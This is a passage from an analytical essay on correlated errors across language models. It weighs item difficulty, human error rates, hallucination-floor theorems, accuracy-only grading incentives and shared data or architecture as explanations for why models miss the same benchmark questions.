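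The best evidence in the reply is that another experiment repeated the result. A NASA-led project involving four universities produced 20 programs for it, and a group that included Kelly also rejected independence. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later developed a formal model of why programs fail together, and concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to prevent it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also rejected independence as a starting assumption, arguing that no experiment could confirm it at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require.

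Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data, from an average rate of about 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. Independently built systems can fail together far more often than chance predicts and still correct many of each other's errors.

### Item response models

Eckhardt and Lee's formula uses the difficulty of every input, but researchers comparing language models usually have only a table of marks. Item response models, which psychologists developed for tests taken by people, estimate difficulty from such a table. A common version is

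P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where t is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, the chance is 73% for a model one unit stronger and 27% for a model one unit weaker. Fitting software looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed marks most probable.

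The formula assumes that the models' answers are independent once these three numbers are fixed. An item response model can therefore serve as a null model that accounts for question difficulty as well as model accuracy.

Difficulty estimates based on many models can be very precise. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 questions from how 1,000 open-weight models scored on them. When they split the models randomly into two halves, the separate estimates from each half correlated at 0.992. But only 869 of the models were distinct, and these came from 50 combinations of base family and size, so each half contained many close relatives of models in the other. The agreement shows that the estimates are reliable for this population, but not that the same questions would be hard for models built differently.

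### Adding difficulty to the null model

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied item response models to the main evidence that language models make the same mistakes. They used the two sources Kim and colleagues had studied, with 72 models from HELM and 451 from the Hugging Face leaderboard. To capture which wrong answers the models chose, they treated every answer option as a separate item. A model gets an item right if it chooses a correct option or does not choose a wrong one.

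They fit a null model to the marks, subtract its predicted probability of success from each mark, and correlate the remainders for every pair of models. A clearly positive correlation means that two models agree more than the null model predicts. They compare the null models of Kim et al. and Goel et al. with two item response models, one that gives every item the same difficulty and one that lets difficulty vary.

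Allowing difficulty to vary made the excess correlations much smaller on both sets of questions. Some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The simplest explanation is that much of the agreement in the earlier studies came from models succeeding on easy questions and failing on hard ones.

The slightly negative values may be a by-product of the method. Fitting a difficulty to each item makes the models' remainders on that item add up to roughly zero, so the remainders must be negatively correlated on average. With 72 models the effect is small, about −0.01. With four, the average correlation would be about −1/3 whatever the models had in common, so the difficulty estimates used to compare A, B, C and D can't come from those four models alone.

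### Similar models hide their own similarity

The same reanalysis gave a reason to doubt that these results show independence. When Jo and colleagues fitted the difficulty model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between those models fell to the level of noise, even though they probably share much of their design and training. As the researchers added models from other developers to the fit, positive correlations appeared between the same OpenAI models.

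Jo and colleagues repeated the exercise with models whose similarity they could control. They trained 40 random forests, 15 small neural networks and two logistic regressions to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A random forest combines many decision trees, so the 40 forests should make similar mistakes. The forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, but their similarity became visible after the researchers added the other two types of model and 25 artificial models whose successes were random.

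The reason is clearest in the extreme case where all the models in a study are copies of model A. They all miss the same 86 items, so the fitted difficulties make those items almost impossible and the other 400 almost trivial. The predictions then match every mark, leaving no correlation to explain. Only models whose results differ from A's could show that the 86 items are hard for A in particular. Jo and colleagues also prove more generally that the less the models or items vary, the more widely parameter values can differ while fitting the data almost equally well.

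The HELM result therefore has two possible explanations that the data can't separate. The models may fail independently once question difficulty is accounted for, or they may be so alike that their shared weaknesses look like question difficulty. Jo and colleagues looked for further structure by giving each model two abilities instead of one. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to a single scale that closely followed overall accuracy.

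The Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more varied contributors, gave a clearer result. Its models formed two clusters that followed their origins, including who contributed them and which model family or development process they came from. Accuracy did not explain the clusters well, and they did not correspond to different strengths, such as mathematics in one and reading in the other. Jo and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not fully explain the similarity among these models.

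This is good evidence that related models fail alike, but it is little evidence for or against a cause common to all families. If a cause made every model on the leaderboard fail the same questions, the estimated difficulty of those questions would rise, and the null model would already account for the shared failures. The remaining correlations can show only what some of the models have in common, not what all of them do.

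### Some item factor can explain any pattern

Jo and colleagues also prove that differences between items can explain any pattern of joint failure. For any number of models and any probabilities for the possible combinations of right and wrong answers, there is a hidden item factor that makes the models' failures independent once it is held fixed.

To prove this, let the hidden factor be the combination of marks an item receives. In the running example, one type of item is "missed by A and B only". On items of this type, A and B fail with probability 1, and C and D with probability 0. The type determines whether each model fails, so the failures are independent once the type is fixed. Four models have at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations of marks, so 16 types are always enough.

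Nobody would accept "missed by A and B only" as an explanation of why A and B missed an item. The theorem matters because more reasonable additions move a null model in the same direction. The model can allow for accuracy, then for difficulty, then for separate skills in law and arithmetic, and each addition can only improve the fit. When Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities in their item response model, the unexplained correlations moved towards zero on both sets of questions. Someone has to judge which differences between items count as legitimate difficulty, because this can't be determined from the marks.

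Marking answers only as right or wrong therefore can't show whether models share errors because the questions are hard or because of a shared training cause. We would expect the same marks on the 100 troublesome items whether they were intrinsically hard or all the models had learned the same falsehoods about them.

The marks can still rule out narrower accounts. Suppose that on each item all four models have the same probability q of failing, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The expected shares of items that exactly one, two and three models miss are then 4E[q(1 − q)³], 6E[q²(1 − q)²] and 4E[q³(1 − q)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second average can't exceed the product of the other two. The example has 80 items that one model misses and 120 that two miss, so it would need at least 80 that exactly three miss, but it has none. The table therefore can't come from a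 single difficulty scale common to all four models, or from a training cause that acts on all four in the same way.

Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null model on theoretical grounds, stating which kinds of agreement it should explain away, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. This makes the assumptions explicit, but it doesn't supply the missing information about the items.

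### Difficulty measured on people

Researchers can measure difficulty without using the models by giving the test to people first. The human error rates then can't depend on which models are later compared. If the models share a failure on a question that people find easy, something other than difficulty would have to explain it.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) contains 664 problems from the mathematics section of South Korea's college entrance exam, dating from 2014 to 2025, and gives real candidates' error rates for 339 of them. Roughly half a million people sit the exam each year. The education platform EBSi collects answers from a large share of them and publishes the error rates for the problems worth three or four points.

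Park and colleagues tested a range of models on the 339 problems, with and without extended reasoning. Human error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across problems without extended reasoning, and 18% with it. The points examiners had assigned to the problems explained 15% and 5%, respectively. Problems that are hard for people thus tend to be hard for models too, but most of the variation has other sources. Noise accounts for some of it, and the strongest models leave little variation to explain, with Gemini 3 Pro solving 99.4% of the problems.

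Even among very hard problems, difficulty for humans doesn't determine which ones a model will solve. On the 23 problems that at least 93% of candidates got wrong, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B solved six and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B solved nine, with only four in common.

The study also found models with similar scores that had improved differently on easy and hard problems. For each model, Park and colleagues measured how much extended reasoning reduced the share of problems on which it did worse than the candidates. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reduction was 24.3 percentage points larger on hard problems than on easy ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 4.0 points smaller on hard problems, although the two models' final accuracy was comparable. Park and colleagues describe such pairs as having opposite failures, but their measure compares improvements, so it depends on each model's initial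 performance as well as on which problems it still misses.

Human error rates are an imperfect measure of how hard a question is for models. Candidates had a time limit, and many of their problems were multiple choice, while the models had to produce a short answer without any options to choose from. A tired student may get a tedious calculation wrong even if a model finds it easy.

A more serious objection is that how hard people find a question may be related to what models learn in training. If many people hold a false belief, models may learn it from the text they write. Controlling for human error rates would then remove part of the training effect too. Human error rates avoid the circularity of estimating difficulty from the models' own errors, but they don't cleanly separate shared failures caused by the task from those caused by training.

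The wording of the questions also gives some information about their difficulty, separate from the models' scores, but not much. Paquin and Jain trained a predictor on numerical representations of each MMLU question and its answer options, and it explained about 13% of the variation in estimated difficulty.

### Easy questions that models still miss

If models failed together mainly because the questions are hard for people, the overlap should largely disappear on questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this with 544 very easy prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 sets of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. At least three of four people had solved each original without help.

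Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, every prompt six times. The best model answered correctly 97.8% of the time, but failures clustered on particular prompts. In 122 sets of prompt variants, at least two models failed at least once, and in 83 of those sets a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. In sets where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the set. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt.

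Particular pictures or wordings seem to cause errors in models from different companies. A missing skill doesn't explain these errors well, because a model that failed one prompt usually solved the other three in the set. Faulty marking is possible but seems unlikely, because reviewers had checked the prompts for ambiguity and a later audit flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct.

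The models also struggled with different tasks than people did. Across 19 task categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts weakens this last result. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it. In a category where models are strong, such as logic, writers probably needed more complicated prompts to make a model fail, and those would also be harder for people. The selection could have produced part of the reversal. It may also have increased the overlap between models, since successors to the trial models are likely to fail the same prompts. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after the prompts were complete, but all came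 from the same three companies as the trial group.

People attempted only the original prompts, so nobody knows whether the variant that 15 models got wrong is harder for people than the others in its set. Even so, the study suggests that some shared failures occur on questions that are hard for current models in particular, rather than for everyone. The cause might be how the models process images, their training data or the training objective, and the concentration of failures isn't evidence for any one of these over the others.

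### Splitting the 486 sound items

Suppose that a large group of people had taken the invented test before any model did. Their error rates divide the 486 sound items into a harder half and an easier half. Each model misses 68 of the hard items and 18 of the easy ones. If the models fail independently within each half, the expected overlap for a pair is as follows:

| Items | Number | Missed by each model | Expected misses in common |
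|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for people | 243 | 68 | 68² / 243 = 19.0 |
| Easy for people | 243 | 18 | 18² / 243 = 1.3 |
| All | 486 | 86 | 20.4 |

Without the split, the expected overlap was 86² / 486 = 15.2 misses. Each pair shares 26, an excess of about 11. Human difficulty therefore accounts for about five of these excess misses, leaving almost six.

For one pair, the remaining excess could easily be luck. Under the new null model, the number of shared misses has a standard deviation of about 3.3, so 26 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the expected number, compared with 3.4 before the split.

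The evidence is stronger when all six pairs are combined. Their overlaps total 156, while the new null model predicts 122. If the models fail independently within each half, the six overlaps are uncorrelated, so the total has a standard deviation of about 8.1 and the excess is 4.2 standard deviations. All four models also miss the same six items, while the null model predicts 1.5 such items. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the excess overlap.

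Finer differences in difficulty are a more plausible explanation, because splitting the items into two halves measures difficulty only crudely. If each model failed 43% of the time on half of the hard items and 13% of the time on the other half, the average for the hard items would still be 28%, but the expected overlap for a pair of models would rise to almost 26. Exact human error rates for each item might show a spread of that size.

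That would explain the pairs but not the whole table. The same probabilities predict about 23 items that exactly three models miss, but the table has none. The cause of the remaining overlap in this example links different pairs of models on different items, so a researcher would have to look for features that two of the models share and the other two lack.

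## How a training objective could produce the same error rate

After the audit and the allowance for human difficulty, the four models' misses still overlap more than chance predicts, so training could still be a cause. But attributing the ceiling to the training objective requires a mechanism that explains why the error rate is near 20% rather than 5% or 50%. The best-developed theory of this kind is about hallucinations, which are plausible false statements.

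It starts from the penalty, or loss, in next-token prediction, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose that 70% of texts continue a certain opening with "yes" and 30% with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of r, its average loss is

−0.7 log r − 0.3 log(1 − r)

which is smallest when r = 0.7. The objective therefore pushes the model to match how often each continuation occurs, not to pick the likelier one every time. A model whose probabilities match real frequencies in this way is calibrated, like a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on days of which 30% turn out wet.

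### A floor from facts seen once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a calibrated model must produce false statements at a certain rate even if its training text contains no errors. The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It does not cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from rules a model can learn. For simplicity, Kalai and Vempala assume that each training document contains at most one fact and is drawn independently from a fixed source.

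Suppose a source states the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often and always correctly, and a model is trained on 1,610 statements from it. About 200 people never appear in the training text, about 322 appear once and about 478 appear more than once. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the source concerns a fact absent from training. Here it is about 200/1,000, or 20%.

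A developer can't observe the missing mass directly but can estimate it from the facts that appear exactly once. These make up 322 of the 1,610 training statements, which is also 20%. If we remove one training statement at random, its fact will be missing from the rest of the text only if it appeared once. The share of statements with once-seen facts therefore estimates how often a new statement will contain an unseen fact. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimator in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

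The next step uses calibration, which Kalai and Vempala apply to whole statements instead of tokens. They group statements by the probability the model gives them, and call the model calibrated if the average probability in the source matches that probability in each group. A calibrated model must then give unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the source. In the example, about 20% of its output must concern people whose birthdays were not in its training text.

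Finally, the training text doesn't show which unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given that text, and that false statements far outnumber true ones. Each person whose birthday is missing from the text has 365 possible birthdays, and 364 of them are wrong, so the model in the example produces false statements 19.9% of the time.

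The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

false-statement rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

M is the number of once-seen facts divided by the number of training statements n, F is the number of facts, and H is the number of possible false statements. The third term is large unless possible false statements vastly outnumber facts. For birthdays, F/H is 1/364, so that term alone is 82 percentage points and the guarantee is uninformative. For lunches, the false combinations of person, food, place and day outnumber the true ones by so much that the term is negligible.

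Kalai and Vempala also show that a much higher lower bound does not hold in general. They construct a calibrated model that repeats training facts most of the time and picks an unseen statement at random with probability M, so its false-statement rate is at most M.

### From classifying statements to generating them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive the floor more generally by showing that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then define a classification test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the source of the training text and half are errors drawn uniformly from E.

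Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem says that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the probability that the source gives them. The proof adds up two kinds of mistake:

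- **Accepted errors.** The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts 5% of all possible errors, it must generate them at least 5% of the time.
- **Rejected valid statements.** If these make up 20% of the source, the model must also put 20% of its probability, to within δ, on statements it rejects. The valid ones among them can absorb at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest falls on errors.

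Each kind of statement makes up half of the test, so the sum of these two shares is twice the classification error rate.

In the birthday example, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1/1,000 to each of the 800 birthdays it has seen and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people. Each of those statements gets a probability of about 2.740 in a million, just below the threshold of 2.747, so the model rejects them all. Half the test consists of valid statements, and the model rejects 20% of these and accepts no errors, so its classification error rate is 10%. The model and the source both give the accepted statements a total probability of 80%, so δ is zero. The theorem guarantees a generation error rate of at least 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

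A model that only repeated the 800 birthdays it had seen would make no errors. But it would give those statements 100% of its probability, while the source gives them 80%, so δ would be 20 points and the floor would vanish. Kalai and colleagues explain why normal training shouldn't produce such a model. Multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted statements by a common factor, then rescaling so that the total is 1, changes the loss at a rate of δ as the factor moves away from 1. As long as δ isn't zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training should keep making it.

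The 2025 paper also covers questions and "I don't know" answers, and it gives a tighter lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts. With 100 million training examples, 20% of which are birthdays that appear only once, any calibrated model must err at least 18.0% of the time, and some calibrated model errs at most 20.1% of the time. The theory therefore comes close to predicting an error rate for this kind of fact.

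The same theorem also gives error floors that don't come from missing facts. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, every trigram model is wrong at least half the time, whoever trained it. The models would share this floor, but the cause would be their design.

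### Why models guess

Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to say that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests discourages this. Suppose a model's best answer has probability q of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns zero, then answering earns q points on average, so the model should answer however small q is.

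A penalty of L points for a wrong answer changes this. Answering is then worth q − L(1 − q), which is above zero only if

q > L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 points and to 90% with a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

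Two OpenAI models show how much this marking can hide. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares them on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

When only accuracy is scored, o4-mini leads by two percentage points, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

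A later experiment suggests that the pressure to guess applies to several companies. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and gave no answer if they weren't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the change.

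On multiple-choice tests, guessing also affects how close models' scores are. Suppose two models lack the answers to 133 of the 500 invented questions, each of which has four options. The model that guesses gets about 33 of these right and scores 80%, while the one that declines to answer them scores 73%. If every developer trains for accuracy, every model guesses and this difference disappears.

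Training could lead models from different developers to similar error rates. Developers train on similar text, so similar shares of the tested facts are missing from it. Next-token prediction leads each model to produce plausible answers for the missing facts, and later training that marks answers only as right or wrong gives no reason to withhold them. This mechanism is an inference from the two theories, which explain why false statements arise and persist but do not address why companies' scores tie.

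The mechanism also requires developers' text to have similar coverage. In the birthday example, a developer who collected twice as many statements would cut the missing mass from 20% to 4%. The drop is this steep because everyone appears equally often in the source. In real text, a few people appear constantly and many others rarely, so a growing collection keeps adding facts that appear only once. If the number of these facts rose as the 0.9th power of the number of statements, for example, doubling the text would lower the floor only from 20% to 18.7%, so developers with quite different amounts of text could have nearly the same floor.

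### Which facts the models miss

The mechanism makes different predictions about error profiles depending on how the developers obtained their text. Suppose two developers each train a model on 1,610 birthday statements from the same source and then test it on all 1,000 people:

| | Separate samples | The same sample |
|---|---|---|
| People each model gets wrong | About 200 | About 200 |
| People both models get wrong | About 40 | About 200 |
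| Error correlation | About 0 | About 1 |
| Chance of the same wrong date when both are wrong | 1 in 364 | 1 in 364 |

Models trained on separate samples have the same error rate because they share an objective and a source, but chance determines which birthdays are missing from each training set. If the models share a sample, the same birthdays are missing for both. A shared objective can therefore produce equal error rates with different error profiles. Random grading noise would produce them too, so the pattern alone is not evidence for either explanation.

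The last row of the table shows that even models trained on identical text should rarely agree on a wrong date if they choose among the unseen dates at random. Frequent agreement on the same wrong answer suggests another cause, such as a falsehood in the text or a shared preference for certain answers. The agreement rates that Kim and colleagues found are too high to come from random guesses about missing facts.

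Even models trained on separate samples will share some errors, because an obscure person is likely to be missing from every developer's text. Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies, with the probability that a fact is missing in place of the probability that a program fails. If the 100 troublesome items described earlier concern obscure facts, the formula gives the error rates and pairwise overlap of the running example. But like any account that treats all four models alike, it can't explain why 120 items produce errors in exactly two models and no items produce errors in exactly three.

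Differences in the training text could explain it. Suppose that C and D learned from an archive of legal records that A and B didn't have. Only A and B would then answer questions about those records incorrectly. Six such archives, each available to a different pair of developers, would account for all 120 items. Archives wouldn't be divided this evenly in practice, but the example shows how an objective could lead every model to answer incorrectly where its training text has gaps, while the text determined which questions each model missed. Developers could check this by counting how often the missed facts occur in their training text.

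Some evidence suggests that facts seen only once in training affect what models produce. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by Miao and Kearns in which the rate of false statements rose with the novelty of the training set, as the theory predicts. Uzunoglu and colleagues also ran their own experiments, varying the share of once-seen facts in training sets about materials and DNA. A larger share led to more correct new outputs in two families of open-weight models, and the relationship weakened when further training made the models less calibrated. These experiments counted discoveries, so they don't show whether the two families made the same mistakes.

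### Why similar floors need not give equal rates

A floor limits error rates only from below. If the floor is 20% for both A and B, A could err 20% of the time and B 45%, for instance because B has too few parameters to store the facts in its training data. Kalai and Vempala give an example of errors above the floor in their theory. Most books and articles appear many times in web text, so the floor for references to them should be low, yet models were known for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason.

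The floor also concerns statements drawn from the same source as the training text, whereas a benchmark's author chooses the questions and can include as many or as few obscure facts as they like. Predicting a score of 80% on a given test would require knowing how many of its answers are missing from each developer's training text.

Developers can also get error rates below the theory's floor. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error, but it isn't calibrated. Later training can also move models away from calibration, the theory's main condition. Reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less calibrated on multiple-choice questions than it had been after next-token prediction. A model that searches the web can also find facts that its training text lacked.

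Later training can remove other errors as well. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials that Kalai and colleagues ran, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spells out the word and reliably counts one. For a while, models from three companies shared this failure, and all three companies used next-token prediction. R1's training also began with next-token prediction, so that objective alone could not have caused the failure.

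In most later theory, the predicted error rate depends on more than the training objective. Das and Srivastava (2026, *Innovation*) focus on the probability that a model, calibrated or not, assigns to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that produces new statements will very probably produce false ones, and more training data alone won't prevent this. Two models trained on the same text with the same objective can still differ in how often they produce new statements, and so can have different lower bounds on their error rates.

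Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, for example, known materials make some untested formulas more plausible than others. If 20% of a model's output is new statements and half of them are true, its false-statement rate is 10% instead of nearly 20%. A model better at picking out plausible candidates will therefore make fewer errors, even if the share of once-seen facts is the same.

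In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study an abstract setting in which an algorithm sees more and more examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection of possible languages for which some algorithm achieves that rate in the long run and no algorithm can do better. The algorithms share no training objective, so a limit of this kind comes from the task. The result does not predict the error rates of real models.

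*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that every language model must make errors. It lists all possible models, pairs each with a different input, and defines the correct answer to that input as something other than the model's answer. Every model is then wrong at least once. The paper also claims that every model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but its proof pairs each model with only one. Repeating every model infinitely often in the list would fix this. With or without that fix, the argument can't explain a ceiling at 80%, because it is compatible with an error rate of one in a billion and its "correct" answers are chosen only to contradict the models.

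### The flat mathematics scores of OPT and Pythia

In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested seven OPT models from Meta and five Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, with between 70 million and 30 billion parameters. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between 19.2% and 20.4% at every size, while the loss fell by 31%. Marín suggests that the architecture causes this ceiling, because the two families were trained independently, but he leaves open whether the limit is fundamental. Both families were also trained by next-token prediction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that objective from the effect of the architecture.

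The level of the scores is hard to explain either way. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would be expected to score about 25%, which means 20% can't be the most these models could learn. Kalai and Vempala's floor doesn't apply either, because mathematical answers are systematic facts.

The scores are also suspiciously close together, at 48 to 51 correct answers out of 250. If the seven OPT models alone had guessed at random and independently, the best and worst would typically have been about 18 answers apart. Something must have made the models' answers similar, and a likely cause is a preference for one answer letter. If every model nearly always chose the same letter, and that letter was correct for about 49 of the questions, they would all score about 20% whatever their size. Ali found a preference almost this strong in Llama-3.2-1B. Counting the letters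 that the OPT and Pythia models chose would test this explanation.

As normally defined, the loss falls when a model gives the right answer a higher probability, so the falling loss does not by itself support Marín's conclusion that larger models become more confident in wrong answers. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the drop from 3.1 to 2.1 means that the typical probability of the right answer rose from about 4.5% to 12%. Both figures are below the 25% that a model would give the right answer if it divided its probability evenly among the four options, so the larger models may simply have been learning to answer in the expected format.

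Marín's other results make the objective an even less likely cause. On arithmetic, the OPT models improved from 2.4% to 31% as they got larger, with the same training objective. In a separate experiment on attention patterns, the unmodified OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B scored 50% and 44% on MMLU questions. Those percentages would fit a sample of 16 questions, so they are very imprecise, but they are hard to reconcile with a firm limit of 20%.

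Later models that also began with next-token prediction do far better on mathematics. The best ones solved nearly all the problems in Park and colleagues' study and in Chen's audited results. Mohsin and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU as a whole. None of these results comes from Marín's 250 questions, and the newer models also had later training, in many cases with rewards for correct answers. The results show that starting with next-token prediction doesn't keep a model near 20% in mathematics, but they don't show how well a model would do with that objective alone.

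## Separating the objective from other things model families share

The last premise of the argument is that the training objective sets the error rate, and no other factor that model families share does. If A, B, C and D all learned by next-token prediction, they probably share several other things. Any of these could produce equal scores, overlapping errors or both.

### Five rival factors

Developers take much of their training text from the same public web pages, so their models may miss the same items because they lack the same facts or learned the same falsehoods.

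Similar architecture can have this effect even if the training texts differ. Nearly all large language models are transformers that read text as tokens rather than individual letters, so they may miscount letters whatever texts they were trained on. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares the internal activations of 16 models from eight families on 800 questions, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Models with random weights, which had no training, averaged 0.864 with each other, while trained models averaged only 0.612. The untrained models' score may be high partly because the measure can give high scores to any two models that receive the same inputs. Similar activations are also poor evidence of similar errors, since pairs of models that gave different answers scored higher (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

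A developer can also train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a practice called distillation. The student copies some of the teacher's mistakes, including arbitrary ones that shared training text would not explain. The teacher's errors cause the student's, so Reichenbach's principle doesn't require a common cause here.

Similar computing budgets could equalise scores even if companies used different methods. Error rates usually fall slowly as developers spend more on training, so a company that spent twice as much as a rival might lead by only one or two percentage points. A 500-item test could not reliably detect that gap.

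Finally, companies watch each other's scores. A developer that trails on a well-known benchmark can add training data for it, and one that has caught up can release its model and work on something else. Scores then cluster near the leader's, regardless of the models' real limits. If this explains the equal scores, they should diverge on a test that no developer has prepared for.

Budgets and competition can both produce equal scores without making models miss the same items. A study of overlapping errors would therefore miss them.

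### Scores that rise together

Companies' benchmark scores have also risen together over the years, but quantities can rise together without a common cause. Elliott Sober raised this objection to Reichenbach's principle. In his best-known example, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the past two centuries, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread. Neither causes the other, and each rises for its own reasons.

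Suppose that two companies each release five models at the same times, with these scores:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 50% | 58% | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Second company | 52% | 64% | 68% | 78% | 80% |

The two series have a correlation of 0.97. But any two series that climb from about 50% to 80% will correlate strongly, even if one company improved its data and the other its network design.

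The usual reply to Sober is that such a correlation doesn't show that the two quantities depend on each other in the sense the principle requires. Successive years, or successive models, are not independent draws from one distribution, because each value starts from the one before. A better test is to compare the changes. The first company's scores rise by 8, 12, 6 and 4 points and the second's by 12, 4, 10 and 2, and these changes have a correlation of only 0.04. If a new training method had lifted both companies in the same period, the changes should have moved together. (Four changes would be far too few to settle a real case.)

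The reply defends the principle but weakens the inference from rising scores. Comparing changes removes any steady trend, including one with a real common cause, such as the falling price of computing. So we can't establish a shared cause from the rise, or rule one out because the changes are uncorrelated. Neither point affects the overlap in errors across test items, because the items have no order in time.

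### When each method has its own difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee's formula for joint failure assumes that one method produces all the programs. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to programs produced by different methods. An input may be hard for programs produced by one method and easy for those produced by another, so each method needs its own difficulty function (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023, *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*).

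Let q₁(x) and q₂(x) be the probabilities that a model from method 1 and a model from method 2 fail item x. If training runs are independent, both models fail x with probability q₁(x)q₂(x). Averaging over items gives

P(both fail) = E[q₁q₂] = E[q₁]E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂)

The covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so models from two methods may fail together less often than independent models would.

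In the earlier example, every model failed with probability 0.6 on 100 troublesome items and 0.1 on the other 400. Suppose that both methods follow this pattern but may have different troublesome items:

| Troublesome items common to both methods | Expected misses in common | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 15 | −0.06 |

Every model has a 20% error rate in every row. In the second row, the difficulty functions differ on 160 items, yet the correlation between the models' failures is zero. This is a counterexample to Rosales and colleagues' claim that different difficulty functions lead to negatively correlated failures.

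The formula suggests comparing overlap within methods with overlap between them. Two models from method 1 fail together at a rate of E[q₁²], and two from method 2 at a rate of E[q₂²]. Subtracting the rate for mixed pairs from the average of these two gives

(E[q₁²] + E[q₂²])/2 − E[q₁q₂] = ½ E[(q₁ − q₂)²]

The difference is zero only if the same items are equally hard under each method. In the last row of the table, pairs from the same method share 40 misses and mixed pairs share 15, a difference of 25.

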